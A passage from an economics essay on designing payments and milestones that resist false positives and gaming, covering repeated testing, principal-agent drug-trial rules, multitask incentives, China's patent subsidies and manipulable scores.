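These calculations assume one test per idea. Suppose instead that the laboratory can test as many ideas as it likes and gets paid if any of them passes. If each worthless idea passes with probability 0.025 and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of k worthless ideas passes is 1 − 0.975^k. The table compares a laboratory that tests k worthless ideas with one that tests a single good idea. It assumes that a good idea costs 10 to develop, worthless ideas cost nothing, and the foundation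 pays the smallest bonus that makes the good idea worth developing.

| Worthless ideas tested | Chance that at least one passes | Likelihood ratio | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 32 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 22% | 3.6 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 40% | 2.0 | 19.9 |
| 40 | 64% | 1.3 | 49.0 |

With 40 attempts, the milestone goes from excellent evidence to almost none, although the test hasn't changed. With 64 attempts, the worthless ideas are more likely to produce a pass than the good one is.

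A laboratory can also get extra attempts by checking a single test repeatedly as the data come in. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 73 percent of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90 percent confidence, some perhaps thinking they were just being efficient. Stopping this way raised the false discovery rate from 33 to 40 percent.

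### Fresh tests, holdouts and limits on attempts

The foundation can restore most of the evidence with a *confirmatory test*. The laboratory picks one idea that has passed, and the foundation tests it again on fresh data. A good idea passes both tests with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A laboratory with 40 worthless ideas gets one through both tests with probability 0.64 × 0.025 = 0.016. The ratio of these probabilities is now about 40, and the expected payment is back to 10.3. But the foundation now rejects 36 percent of good ideas instead of 20 percent.

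The confirmatory test works because the laboratory gets only one attempt at it. If the laboratory could submit every idea that had passed the first test, the ratio would be 26. If it could repeat the confirmatory test 40 times on its chosen idea, the ratio would fall to 1.6.

All these figures assume that luck in each test is independent. If the 40 ideas are minor variants tested on the same patients, their results will tend to rise and fall together, so the laboratory has fewer than 40 independent chances and the table exaggerates the problem. But dependence between the first test and the confirmatory one hurts the foundation. Suppose a contaminated reagent made the worthless idea look good, and the second test uses reagent from the same supplier. If the idea now passes the second test half the time, the ratio is only 2. A confirmatory test by a different team with its own materials would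 be better than a repeat in the same laboratory.

The foundation could instead divide the allowed false-positive rate by the number of attempts, which here gives 0.025/40 = 0.000625. If the test stays the same size, a good idea passes only about a third of the time. Doubling the size of the test raises that to 77 percent. Two separate tests with the same total data and the same false-positive rate per idea would pass a good idea 64 percent of the time. So one big test can be more efficient, but two separate tests protect better against a fault that affects everything in one of them.

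When the laboratory's product is a prediction or a computer program, the foundation can hold back some data for the final test. These *holdout data* no longer provide an independent test once the laboratory learns its score and can try again. Splitting the data doesn't help if the final figure comes from a model's predictions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study methods that estimate a model from past data and use it to predict how well a new policy would have done. They show that the winner's curse can produce large spurious benefits even with split samples, randomised data and a well-specified model. A milestone should therefore depend on measured outcomes where possible.

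Limiting the number of attempts also works, but only if the foundation can count them. A laboratory may test ideas privately and report only the one that succeeds. This does harm if the laboratory can submit the private result as proof, but not if the official test starts after the laboratory has named its idea, because that test is then confirmatory.

Charging for each attempt removes the need to count attempts. Suppose the bonus is 13 and every official test costs the laboratory 0.33. Testing a worthless idea earns an average of 0.025 × 13 = 0.325, so each attempt loses money on average, however many the laboratory makes. A laboratory with a good idea still makes a small average profit of 0.8 × 13 − 10 − 0.33 = 0.07.

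### Is a worthless drug worth testing?

Drug companies already pay for their own trials, and this cost can keep worthless drugs out. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, study the case in which the company knows whether its drug works and the regulator doesn't. If a trial costs C, approval is worth R, and a worthless drug passes with probability α, the company has no reason to test a worthless drug as long as

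C ≥ αR.

In their example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 80 percent of effective drugs and 5 percent of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect to lose $5 million by testing it, so only effective drugs enter trials. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect to gain $40 million, so companies test ineffective drugs too. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, the regulator will approve, on average, five ineffective drugs for every four effective ones, and about 56 percent of approved drugs won't work. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.5 percent would make testing an ineffective drug unprofitable again, with an expected loss of $5 million.

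So the conventional 5 percent significance level may be too lenient for a valuable prize and needlessly strict for a small one. Tetenov (2016) had already tied the acceptable false-positive rate to the ratio of cost to profit.

Bates and colleagues apply the rule to simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) standards. They assume a fairly low total cost of $50 million for the final trials, because a company testing a placebo would want cheap trials. The break-even profit in the table is this cost divided by the placebo's chance of approval.

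| Evidence required | Placebo's chance of approval | Break-even profit | Expected gain from testing a placebo if approval is worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two significant trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion | −$44 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | $10 billion | $0 |
| Either of two trials significant | 4.94% | $1 billion | $444 million |

The most lenient standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial with a significant result and one without.

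The FDA has since moved from asking for two trials to asking, by default, for one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, as Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that this changed the FDA's policy but not the law, which has allowed single-trial approval since 1997. In practice, the change had begun years earlier. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study.

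Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of the announcement, has argued that one trial can have the same statistical power as two, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The calculation above shows that this is true if the trial is large enough, but the false-positive rate also matters. One trial at the conventional level would pass 2.5 percent of placebos. If the trial cost $50 million, testing a placebo would break even when a pass brought a profit of $2 billion, or less if one trial costs less than two. Requiring confirmatory evidence should raise the break-even profit by an amount that depends on how hard it would be to produce that evidence for a drug that doesn't work.

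Companies also face checks that the formula leaves out. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence, and patients may sue. Bates and colleagues acknowledge both, and also a more basic problem, which is that companies seldom know whether their drugs work. The rule deters companies that know their drug is worthless, but a company that only doubts its drug may still run a trial. Suppose a company thinks its drug has a 5 percent chance of being effective. Even with the 0.5 percent false-positive rate and a $1 billion prize, it can expect to net about $35 million from a $10 million trial with 80 percent power. If every company were in this position, about 11 percent of approvals would be false.

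### Choosing the size and strictness of the trial

A stricter standard can also keep out good drugs. A company with an effective drug and a trial with 80 percent power will test the drug only if 0.8R exceeds C, which may not hold for a drug with few patients. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) count these missing drugs as errors, along with false positives. They also let the company choose the size of its trial. A company whose drug is worse than the existing treatment always chooses the smallest trial allowed, because more data would cost more and make failure more likely. A minimum trial size therefore helps screen out bad drugs as well as making the result more reliable. Using data on three major categories of drugs, they find that the conventional 5 percent level fits the median revenue reasonably well, but this does not show that it suits drugs with revenues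 far from the median.

A regulator who doesn't know how promising each drug is can offer a choice of tests. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, show how to design the tests so that each company picks the one that suits its drug. Suppose approval is worth 100 to a company. A lenient test passes 88 percent of effective drugs and 5 percent of ineffective ones, and costs the company 25. A strict test passes 59 percent and 0.5 percent, and costs 10. A company that thinks its drug has a 70 percent chance of working can expect to net about 38 from the lenient test and 31 from the strict one. A company that puts the chance at 20 percent can expect to lose 3.4 on the lenient test and gain 2.2 on the strict one. Each company's choice therefore shows how promising it thinks its drug is, and the more doubtful drug gets the stricter test.

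### Milestones for accumulating evidence

The rule C ≥ αR requires the regulator to know the prize. Bates and colleagues avoid this by letting the permitted profit rise with the strength of the evidence. They measure evidence with an *e-value*, a number calculated from the data that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the product is worthless. If the regulator caps the company's profit at C times the e-value, a worthless product can't earn more than its trial cost on average. One example is the likelihood ratio of the data. Another e-value equals 40 if the product passes a test that a worthless product passes 2.5 percent of the time, and 0 if it fails.

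They also prove that if the regulator has no idea what fraction of products are worthless, only these contracts give it the best possible worst-case outcome. When nearly all products are worthless, any contract that makes the worthless ones profitable leaves the regulator worse off than having no contract.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the idea to an agent who can keep collecting data and stop at any time. An ordinary significance test doesn't work here, because a worthless product will almost surely pass eventually if the agent can keep checking the results. Chugg and colleagues use a running version of the e-value, called an *e-process*, whose average for a worthless product is at most 1 whatever stopping rule the agent uses. Ville's inequality then implies that a worthless product has at most a 1/a chance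 of ever reaching evidence level a.

This gives a simple rule for milestone payments. If the principal pays r_j the first time the evidence reaches level a_j, a worthless product can't be profitable as long as

r_1/a_1 + r_2/a_2 + … ≤ C.

For example, suppose starting the project costs a laboratory 10. The foundation could pay 100 when the evidence reaches 20 and another 500 when it reaches 100. A worthless product would then earn at most 100/20 + 500/100 = 10 on average, however long the laboratory kept testing. The foundation could move money from the later milestone to the earlier one, but each unit moved would count five times as much toward the limit of 10, so it could pay at most 200 for the first milestone, with nothing left for the second.

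In this model, the laboratory pays only the entry cost, so further testing is free. If each round also cost money, the contract would still deter worthless products but might also deter some good ones. Chugg and colleagues mention a different approach by Nguyen and others, in which the principal influences what agents submit by controlling their future access to testing.

### Paying engineers for launches

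Unlike a regulator, who usually can't choose how much a drug will earn, an employer can choose how to reward an engineer. In *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an engineer develops a new product feature and decides whether to run an A/B test. The firm launches the feature if the measured effect exceeds a fixed threshold.

With probability 1 − p, the feature has a default value θ₀, which both sides know. With probability p, it has an alternative value θ₁, which only the engineer knows. Neither side knows in advance which of the two is the real value. The test costs the engineer c and the firm κ. Because the test is noisy, a feature worth θ launches with some probability P(θ), which rises with θ. The expected surplus from testing is

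(1 − p)θ₀P(θ₀) + pθ₁P(θ₁) − c − κ.

After a launch, the engineer receives

β + max(αθ, −r).

Here β is a launch bonus, α is the engineer's share of the feature's long-run value, and r is a cap on what the engineer can lose through that share. Without a launch, there is no payment. Liu and colleagues judge each contract by its *guarantee*, the fraction of the available surplus that the firm is certain to keep in expectation, whatever the value of θ₁. A contract has a positive guarantee only if the engineer runs every test with a positive surplus and no test with a negative one.

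Without the cap, an engineer who bears half the cost and receives half the value, including losses, earns half the surplus and so makes the right choice. Capping the engineer's losses can make a test worth running for the engineer even when its total cost exceeds its expected value. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and the firm launches it whenever the measured effect is positive. This happens 80 percent of the time for the good version and 20 percent for the bad one, so the expected value from launches is 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 3. If the test costs each side 1.6, the total cost is 3.2 and the test isn't worth running. An engineer with an uncapped half share expects to receive 1.5 and doesn't run it. But if the engineer can lose at most 2 on a bad launch instead of 5, the expected payment is 0.4 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8. The engineer now runs the test, and the firm loses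 0.4 on average.

The firm can fix this by cutting the value share to about 30 percent and adding a launch bonus of about 1.1. The engineer then expects to receive 1.55 from the bad test, which is less than the test costs. The smaller share makes the cap less valuable to the engineer, and the bonus keeps worthwhile tests attractive. The engineer now makes the right choice for every θ₁, and the firm keeps at least 53 percent of the surplus.

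Liu and colleagues prove that the answer depends on the cap when the default value is high enough to justify the test if the alternative is worth nothing:

- With an intermediate cap, between about 1.3 and 7.3 in this example, every contract with a positive guarantee includes a launch bonus.
- With a higher cap, a value share alone leads the engineer to run the right tests.
- With a lower cap, no contract has a positive guarantee. The only candidate sets the bonus equal to the cap, so the bonus cancels the engineer's loss from a bad launch. The engineer then has no reason to avoid any of the harmful tests.

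Even with an intermediate or high cap, the guarantee may be zero if the engineer bears a large share of the testing cost. It approaches 100 percent as that share shrinks. Raising the cap can also lower the guarantee. In the example, it is 53 percent with a cap of 2 but about 5 percent with a cap of 7.3, because the engineer would get nearly all of the surplus from some tests that are barely worth their cost.

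The negative result is often less serious than this emphasis on tests that barely pay suggests. With a conventional significance threshold, very harmful features almost never launch, and mildly harmful ones do little damage. In Liu and colleagues' numerical illustration of a high default value, the worst possible test loses about 0.0001 on average and costs 0.75 to run. The damage in the example above is much larger because the firm launches anything with a positive estimate. Liu and colleagues also consider a firm that wants a guarantee only for tests with a minimum surplus. Whenever such a guarantee is possible with a high default value, the best contract includes a launch bonus.

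A bonus alone is best when the default value is zero, which Liu and colleagues consider realistic given Berman and Van den Bulte's evidence. Suppose a feature is equally likely to do nothing or to be worth an amount that only the engineer knows. The test has a standard error of 10 and a launch threshold of 19.6, so a useless feature passes 2.5 percent of the time, and the test costs each side 2. The test is worth running if the amount is above about 18. A launch bonus of 8.6 makes the engineer run it in exactly those cases, and the firm keeps at least 71 percent of the surplus. Giving the engineer half the value leads to the same tests, but the firm keeps only 50 percent of the surplus. The firm keeps more with a bonus because a more valuable feature raises only the engineer's chance of being paid, while with a value share it also raises the size of the payment.

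The bonus doesn't encourage the engineer to test features certain to be useless. Such a test would earn 0.025 × 8.6 ≈ 0.2 on average and cost the engineer 2, so the bonus passes the same check as the prize for drug approval.

But a pure bonus depends only on how often features launch, so it gives too little reason to test an idea that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it worked. When the engineer's private knowledge could be any distribution of values in which the idea has at least a given chance of not being harmful, no contract of this form has a positive guarantee over all worthwhile tests. A positive guarantee is possible if it covers only tests with a large enough surplus, and the best contract then combines a bonus with a value share.

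Liu and colleagues consider only *affine* contracts, which pay a fixed bonus plus a constant share of value, subject to the cap. In their numerical experiments, these do nearly as well as more complicated contracts in which pay never falls as value rises. But contracts in their model pay nothing for a feature that doesn't launch, so they can't reward a useful failure as Manso's can. The model also assumes that the firm eventually learns the feature's true value, but the engineer may leave before then.

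The fixed test is a bigger limitation. The firm can't raise the launch threshold, recruit more users or repeat a successful test, although any of these would reduce false positives directly. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that firms usually set such rules for the whole testing platform rather than for each project. The engineer also makes only one decision about one feature. An engineer who can easily test a new variant every week is more like the laboratory with 40 worthless ideas, and the firm should pay the bonus only after a second successful test on fresh users.

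## Accurate measures of the wrong thing

A second test on fresh data protects a funder against luck, but not against a measure that is misaligned with what the funder wants. Suppose a foundation pays a laboratory for each compound it screens. Anyone can check the count, and it measures exactly how much screening the laboratory did. But the foundation also wants the laboratory to think about which compounds are worth screening, and the count doesn't measure that, however carefully the foundation checks it.

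### When the best bonus is no bonus

Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991, and Holmström gives a simple version in his Nobel lecture. An agent has two tasks, such as selling a product and looking after the firm's reputation. The firm can count sales exactly, but customer feedback is a poor measure of reputation, partly because unhappy customers are more likely to send it.

If the tasks don't compete for the agent's time, the firm can set each bonus separately. It should pay the agent the full value of each extra sale, since sales are measured exactly and the bonus therefore adds no risk. The bonus for reputation should follow the earlier formula for a single noisy task. With ρk = 1 and a variance of 4, it would be a fifth of the value of the added reputation.

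Usually the tasks do compete. Suppose the foundation can't measure the laboratory's thinking at all, but the laboratory does some of it anyway out of interest. A unit of screening is worth p_1 to the foundation, a unit of thinking is worth p_2, and each extra unit of screening displaces γ units of thinking. The best bonus for a unit of screening is then

p_1 − γp_2.

The foundation should pay for the value of the extra screening minus the value of the thinking it displaces. If both kinds of work are worth 10 per unit and a unit of screening displaces half a unit of thinking, the best bonus is 5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is zero.

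In the extreme case, the laboratory doesn't care how it divides its hours between the tasks. Suppose it would do 10 hours of research a week for its own sake, and the result is worth 4√(hours of screening × hours of thinking). On a fixed grant, the laboratory will split its time equally if the foundation asks, and the result is worth 20. If the foundation offers any bonus for screening, however small, the laboratory will spend all its time screening, and the result will be worth nothing even if a bigger bonus makes it screen for more hours.

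With a noisy measure of thinking, the foundation can pay for both tasks. But the two bonuses have to be equal, or the laboratory will neglect whichever task pays less. The noise keeps the bonus for thinking low, so the bonus for screening has to be low too. With the same numbers as before, each bonus is a fifth of the value of the work, even though the foundation can measure screening perfectly.

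A funder can therefore encourage work it can't measure by paying less for the work that competes with that work. Holmström thinks BP's failure to do this was probably one cause of its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but it's much harder to tell whether staff are following every safety rule.

The argument for paying no bonus assumes that the agent will do some work without one. This is plausible for an academic laboratory that chose its own field, but a commercial contractor with no bonus might do neither task.

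### How much surplus a misaligned measure loses

A measure can also count worthless work. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that a contract that pays on something other than the principal's objective generally can't provide ideal incentives, even for a risk-neutral agent. If value and the measure are both linear in effort, a short calculation gives the size of the loss.

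Suppose the agent divides its effort among several activities. Let e be the list of efforts, v the value of a unit of each activity, and g the amount a unit of each adds to the measure. The total value is v·e, the sum of each effort times its unit value, and the measure is g·e. The agent's cost is |e|²/2, half the sum of the squared efforts. There is no noise, and the agent is risk-neutral.

If the principal pays b per unit of the measure, the agent maximises b(g·e) − |e|²/2 and so chooses e = bg. The surplus, meaning value minus cost, is

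b(v·g) − b²|g|²/2.

The best bonus rate is therefore b = v·g/|g|², which gives a surplus of (v·g)²/(2|g|²). If the principal could pay for value directly, the agent would choose e = v and the surplus would be |v|²/2. Economists call this ideal outcome the *first best*. The share of it that the principal and agent achieve is

(v·g)²/(|v|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between v and g.

In Holmström's example, value is e_1 but the measure is e_1 + e_2, so v = (1, 0), g = (1, 1) and the angle is 45 degrees. The best bonus rate is one half. At that rate, the agent puts half a unit of effort into each activity, which creates value of 0.5 at a cost of 0.25. The surplus is 0.25, half the first-best surplus of 0.5. If the principal paid the full rate of 1, the agent would put a whole unit into each activity, and the cost would equal the value, leaving no surplus.

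| Measure, when value is e_1 | Best bonus rate | Share of first-best surplus |
|---|---|---|
| e_1 | 1 | 100% |
| e_1 + 0.5e_2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| e_1 + e_2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| e_1 + 2e_2 | 0.2 | 20% |
| e_2 | 0 | 0% |

The loss can be just as large when the measure leaves out valuable work. If value is e_1 + e_2 and the measure is only e_1, the angle is again 45 degrees and half the surplus is lost. But the best bonus rate is now 1, because the measure includes no worthless work and, in this model, effort on one activity doesn't make the other harder. If it did, the best rate would be lower, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

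A principal can usually motivate a risk-neutral agent easily by letting it keep the full gain from its work. That doesn't help here, because the agent would have a full stake in the measure rather than in the value. The measure has no noise, so the principal knows e_1 + e_2 exactly, but not how much of it is e_1. The easiest way for the agent to reach any total is to split its effort equally.

For the same reason, replacing the bonus with a milestone doesn't help. Suppose the principal pays 0.25 when the measure reaches 1. An idle agent never reaches that milestone, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the agent earns no rent. But the agent still puts half a unit into each activity, and the surplus is still 0.25.

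Past data wouldn't reveal this problem. Before anyone paid on the measure, the agent had no reason to spend effort on e_2, so the measure tracked value perfectly.

A measure can also be right on average and still direct effort badly. In Baker's model, the agent learns something privately before it acts. Suppose half of a laboratory's projects are worth 2 per unit of effort and half are worth nothing, and only the laboratory knows which are which. A unit of effort on either kind produces one patent. Each patent is worth 1 on average, and the best bonus is 1 per patent. But this bonus leads the laboratory to work equally hard on both kinds of project, which loses half the surplus.

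The principal can do better with another measure that the activities affect in different proportions. If the principal could also measure e_2 exactly, it could pay 1 for each unit of the total and deduct 1 for each unit of e_2. The agent would then put all its effort into e_1, and nothing would be lost. If the second measure is noisy, though, the deduction exposes the agent to risk.

### Choosing an agent who already cares

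Holmström and Milgrom's remedy was to give the two kinds of task to different people. A foundation could pay a contractor for each compound it screens and give an academic laboratory a fixed grant to decide which compounds to screen. But some jobs can't be split this way, because one person has to divide a single budget between activities.

For such jobs, *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) suggests appointing someone who cares about the badly measured activity even more than the principal does. In the model, a manager divides a firm's resources between two activities, such as innovation and current profit. The manager privately learns how productive each will be, and the firm uses bonuses to get the manager to act on that knowledge. If patent counts measure innovation less well than accounts measure profit, the firm should reward profit more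 strongly. But this draws too many resources away from innovation, and a manager who likes innovation will correct for it.

The manager's choice of a, the share of resources for innovation, is

a = α_M + (b_1ε_1 − b_2ε_2)/c.

Here α_M is the share the manager would choose without bonuses, b_1 and b_2 are the bonus rates on patents and profit, and c is the manager's cost of departing from α_M. The terms ε_1 and ε_2, which only the manager knows, describe how strongly resources will affect each measure. Both average 1.

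For example, suppose the firm wants to put half its resources into innovation on average. The effect of resources on measured profit has a correlation of 0.9 with their effect on true profit, while the corresponding correlation for innovation is only 0.1. With every other parameter set to 1, the formulas give the following results.

| | Manager who shares the firm's preference | Best manager |
|---|---|---|
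| Preferred share for innovation | 50% | 70% |
| Bonus rate on patents | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Bonus rate on profit | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Average share for innovation | 37% | 50% |
| Gain from using the manager's knowledge | 0.152 | 0.165 |

The manager who cares more about innovation gets a larger bonus for profit, because the firm can now reward profit without causing the manager to neglect innovation. So a firm may be sincere about its social mission even if it pays its chief executive mainly for profit. But the firm should prefer a biased manager only when it measures one activity better than the other. If it measures both equally badly, it should hire someone who shares its preferences.

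Choosing the best manager helps only a little in this example. If the firm could see everything the manager knows, the gain would be 0.5. The best manager achieves 33 percent of that, compared with 30 percent for a manager who shares the firm's preferences. Choosing the best manager corrects the average allocation, but that manager still responds to patent counts that reveal little about innovation.

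The basic model also assumes that the firm can see what candidates care about. Chaigneau and colleagues separately consider candidates who signal their preferences through personal sacrifices such as volunteering, and find that these signals can exaggerate the differences between candidates. They cite, as evidence that fits the theory, hospitals that tie chief executives' pay mainly to financial results. But hospitals might do this simply because financial results are easy to count.

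### China's patent subsidies

A patent is an attractive milestone because a government office has examined the invention and anyone can look up the result. Chinese local governments began paying for patents in 1999, starting with Shanghai, and by 2007 nearly every province had a subsidy programme. Domestic patent applications grew by about 30 percent a year between 1999 and 2009.

Some of the programmes covered the application fee, some covered the examination fee, and some paid a reward only if the office granted the patent. The rewards ranged from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet.

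To get a patent, an applicant has to request an examination within three years of filing and then satisfy the examiner that the invention is useful, new and not obvious. The examiner doesn't judge how much the invention is worth. The applicant chooses how much to claim. A broad claim makes it harder for competitors to copy the invention with small changes, but it is harder to get through the examination. An applicant who is rewarded for getting a patent can therefore improve the odds by claiming less, which makes the patent less valuable.

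In *Patent statistics*, Dang and Motohashi (2013) studied 592,547 domestic applications from 1998 to 2008 for invention patents, the only type of Chinese patent that requires a full examination. Filing subsidies reduced the chance that an application would lead to a patent, which suggests that applicants filed more ideas that they later dropped or that examiners rejected. Examination subsidies raised the chance of a grant, mainly because more applicants requested an examination.

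Rewards for grants also raised the chance of a grant, but they came with narrower claims. Dang and Motohashi measured breadth by counting the nouns in each patent's main claim, because each noun tends to add a condition that a rival product must meet to infringe. For example, a claim to "a chair with a cushion and a footrest" covers fewer products than a claim to "a chair". The count is crude, because a complicated invention may need many nouns even if its claim is broad, but the comparison controls for the field of technology and for whether the patent covers a device or a process.

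Universities, research institutes and individuals seem to have been more willing than businesses to narrow their patents to win grants. Dang and Motohashi suggest that businesses need broad patents to protect their products from imitation. If so, a business resembles the biased manager in the last model, since it already cares about something the reward leaves out.

A later version of Dang and Motohashi's *Patent statistics* matched patents to a survey of industrial firms to estimate how much the subsidies had inflated patent counts. By 2008, subsidies had raised a typical firm's applications by an estimated 23 percent and its granted patents by 26 percent. Both counts still rose with spending on research, so they remained informative. If most of the extra applications had been unpatentable, examiners would have rejected them, and grants would have risen by less than applications. Grants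 instead rose by a similar percentage, so counting only granted patents didn't remove the inflation.

The evidence on narrow claims is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. The analysis controls for the year and for five leading regions, but not for every province. If provinces that paid for grants also had less ambitious inventors, claims there might have been narrower even without the rewards. The effect also wasn't statistically significant among state-owned or private Chinese firms in a smaller sample that excluded the largest applicants.

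### Did the quality of patents fall?

In *China's Patent Subsidy Policy and its Impacts on Invention and Patent Quality* (2019), Lin, Wu and Wu concluded that quality did not decline as the number of patents jumped. In *Could government lead the way?* (2021), they went further and concluded that the subsidies had improved quality. They took claims and citations from Google Patents and compared provinces before and after each launched its subsidy programme, using data from 1995 to 2010. The average Chinese patent application had 4.2 claims in 1993 and 6.2 in 2010.

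The headline result is less favourable than it sounds, because it concerns the *total* number of claims, citations and inventors in each province. A province that files twice as many patents of the same quality doubles all three. The analysis also estimates the effect on the number of applications, using the same method and data, so subtracting that effect from the effect on each total gives the change per application.

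| | Long-run effect of subsidies on province total | Implied change per application |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | +50% | |
| Claims | +55% | +3% |
| Citations from later patents | +61% | +7% |
| Inventors | +57% | +5% |

These changes are small, and Lin and colleagues don't report how precise the estimates are. They do report two measures that are already averages: the share of applications that applicants withdrew and the share of patents that owners kept in force for at least five years. Neither changed significantly, but the margins of error are about seven percentage points either way, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

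The results still count against the idea that subsidies produced mostly worthless applications. If applications rose by 50 percent, the extra ones made up a third of the new total. If nobody had cited them, citations per application would have fallen by about a third, and the estimates show no sign of such a fall.

Other results in the same paper are mixed. In the city estimates, subsidies raised claims per application by about 25 percent and citations by 31 percent. However, those estimates don't control for research spending or for lasting differences between cities in the same province. Lin and colleagues also attribute higher quality particularly to programmes that favoured the most innovative firms, but the same subtraction gives about 11 percent fewer claims and 10 percent fewer citations per application under those programmes. I therefore read the evidence as showing roughly stable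 quality, not an improvement.

| | Dang and Motohashi | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1998–2008 | 1995–2010 |
| Data | 592,547 applications | 421 annual observations of provinces |
| Measures of quality | Grants, nouns in the main claim | Claims, citations, inventors, withdrawals, renewals |
| Treatment of subsidies | Filing, examination and grant subsidies separately | Mainly one variable for having any programme |
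| Control for differences between provinces | Five leading regions | Every province |

The measures explain more of the disagreement than the years, which overlap too much to account for it. The number of claims doesn't measure their breadth, since an applicant can file ten narrow claims. Rewards for patent grants could therefore make patents narrower without reducing the number of claims.

Combining the subsidies in a single variable could also hide their effects, because in the 2013 study filing subsidies lowered the chance of a grant and examination subsidies raised it. Lin and colleagues tested rewards for grants separately and found no significant effect, but they didn't measure breadth. Their design deals better with lasting differences between provinces, while Dang and Motohashi's noun count is closer to what a reward for grants would distort. Both studies could be right if subsidies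 made patents narrower but left average citations about the same.

Other studies find clearer harm where examination is weaker or pressure to meet a numerical target is stronger. Long and Wang, cited by Lin and colleagues, found no link between patent promotion and the quality of invention patents, but a negative link for utility models and design patents, which don't need a full examination. In *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied InnoCom, a programme that encourages firms to hold more patents but disregards their quality. They found that it lowered the value of patents, either because new ones were worse or because firms traded patents inefficiently.

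A 2021 article in *Nature Biotechnology*, as summarised by the blog China IPR, found that government targets increased the number of patents and that patents filed near the end of the year received fewer citations. Comparing months avoids the problem with comparing provinces, but applicants may also rush out weaker work in December for reasons unrelated to government targets.

### What happened when the subsidies ended

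In January 2021, the national patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration, sided with the critics. It complained in a notice that some local governments "blindly pursue quantitative indicators" and told them to eliminate subsidies for patent applications. According to China IP Law Update, subsidies for filing and examination were to end by June 30, 2021, and rewards for granted patents by 2025.

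AFD China's *China to End All Patent Subsidies* explains that, until then, local governments could subsidize only granted invention patents and cover no more than half of the official fees, so nobody could profit from the subsidy alone. In 2022, Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* reported that local governments also had to cut their remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year.

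Managing IP's *Data* reports that Chinese applicants filed fewer patents at major patent offices after the government cancelled the subsidies, and that local lawyers expected the decline to continue for years. We would expect this decline if the subsidies had been paying for excess applications. But in the notice cancelling the subsidies, the government also told officials to crack down on applications that didn't protect real innovation, which would reduce filings too.

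The fall in filings doesn't show whether quality improved, because the missing applications could have been junk or good inventions whose owners could no longer afford the fees. To find out, researchers would need to compare the breadth, citations and renewals of patents from provinces that cut their subsidies at different times.

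## Gaming a known measure, and designing measurement against it

Once laboratories spend money to inflate a measure, the information left in it depends more on how much the inflation varies across laboratories than on how large the inflation is.

Suppose a laboratory's score would equal its true quality, θ, if nobody paid on the score. The foundation now pays b for each point. The laboratory can add a points without improving anything, at a cost of a²/(2g), where g is its skill at gaming. It does best by choosing a = bg, so the foundation sees a score of

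x = θ + bg.

If every laboratory has the same g and the foundation knows it, the foundation can fully correct for gaming. With b = 2 and g = 3, each laboratory adds 6 points and the foundation subtracts 6 from every score. The gaming is still wasteful because it costs each laboratory 6, but a laboratory that stopped while the others continued would look 6 points worse than it is.

Now suppose g varies between laboratories and has nothing to do with quality. The foundation can subtract the average inflation, but a high score may still come from a good laboratory or from one that is good at gaming. If θ and g each have a variance of 1, the variance of the score is 1 + b², and only 1 of that comes from quality. For each point by which a laboratory beats the average, the foundation should raise its estimate of the laboratory's quality by

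Cov(x, θ)/Var(x) = 1/(1 + b²).

| Reward per point (b) | Weight the score deserves | Estimated quality if the score is 2 above average | Chance that the higher scorer of two is really better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 above average | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 above average | 75% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 above average | 65% |

(The last column assumes normal distributions.)

This is Goodhart's law derived from incentives. Data from before the contract come from the first row, where the score is a perfect guide, and the relationship weakens because the foundation pays on the score. But it weakens gradually, and a score with b = 1 is still well worth having, so Strathern's stricter version doesn't hold here.

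The formula looks like the one for the winner's curse, with b² in place of the noise variance. But a fresh test doesn't average out gaming as it does luck, because the laboratory is equally skilled at gaming both tests.

### How much weight to put on a score that people can inflate

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study a principal who uses a score to decide how much to give each agent, such as a college awarding scholarships based on test results. The principal wants the amount to match the agent's quality, but putting more weight on the score also increases the reward for gaming it. In the example, the foundation therefore now sets b when it decides how far to trust the score.

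A foundation that has seen only clean data will start by giving the measure a weight of 1. Laboratories respond by gaming the measure, and the new data justify a weight of only 0.5. At 0.5 they game it less, and the next data justify 0.8. If the foundation keeps re-estimating, the weight settles at 0.68, where the resulting data justify the weight already in use.

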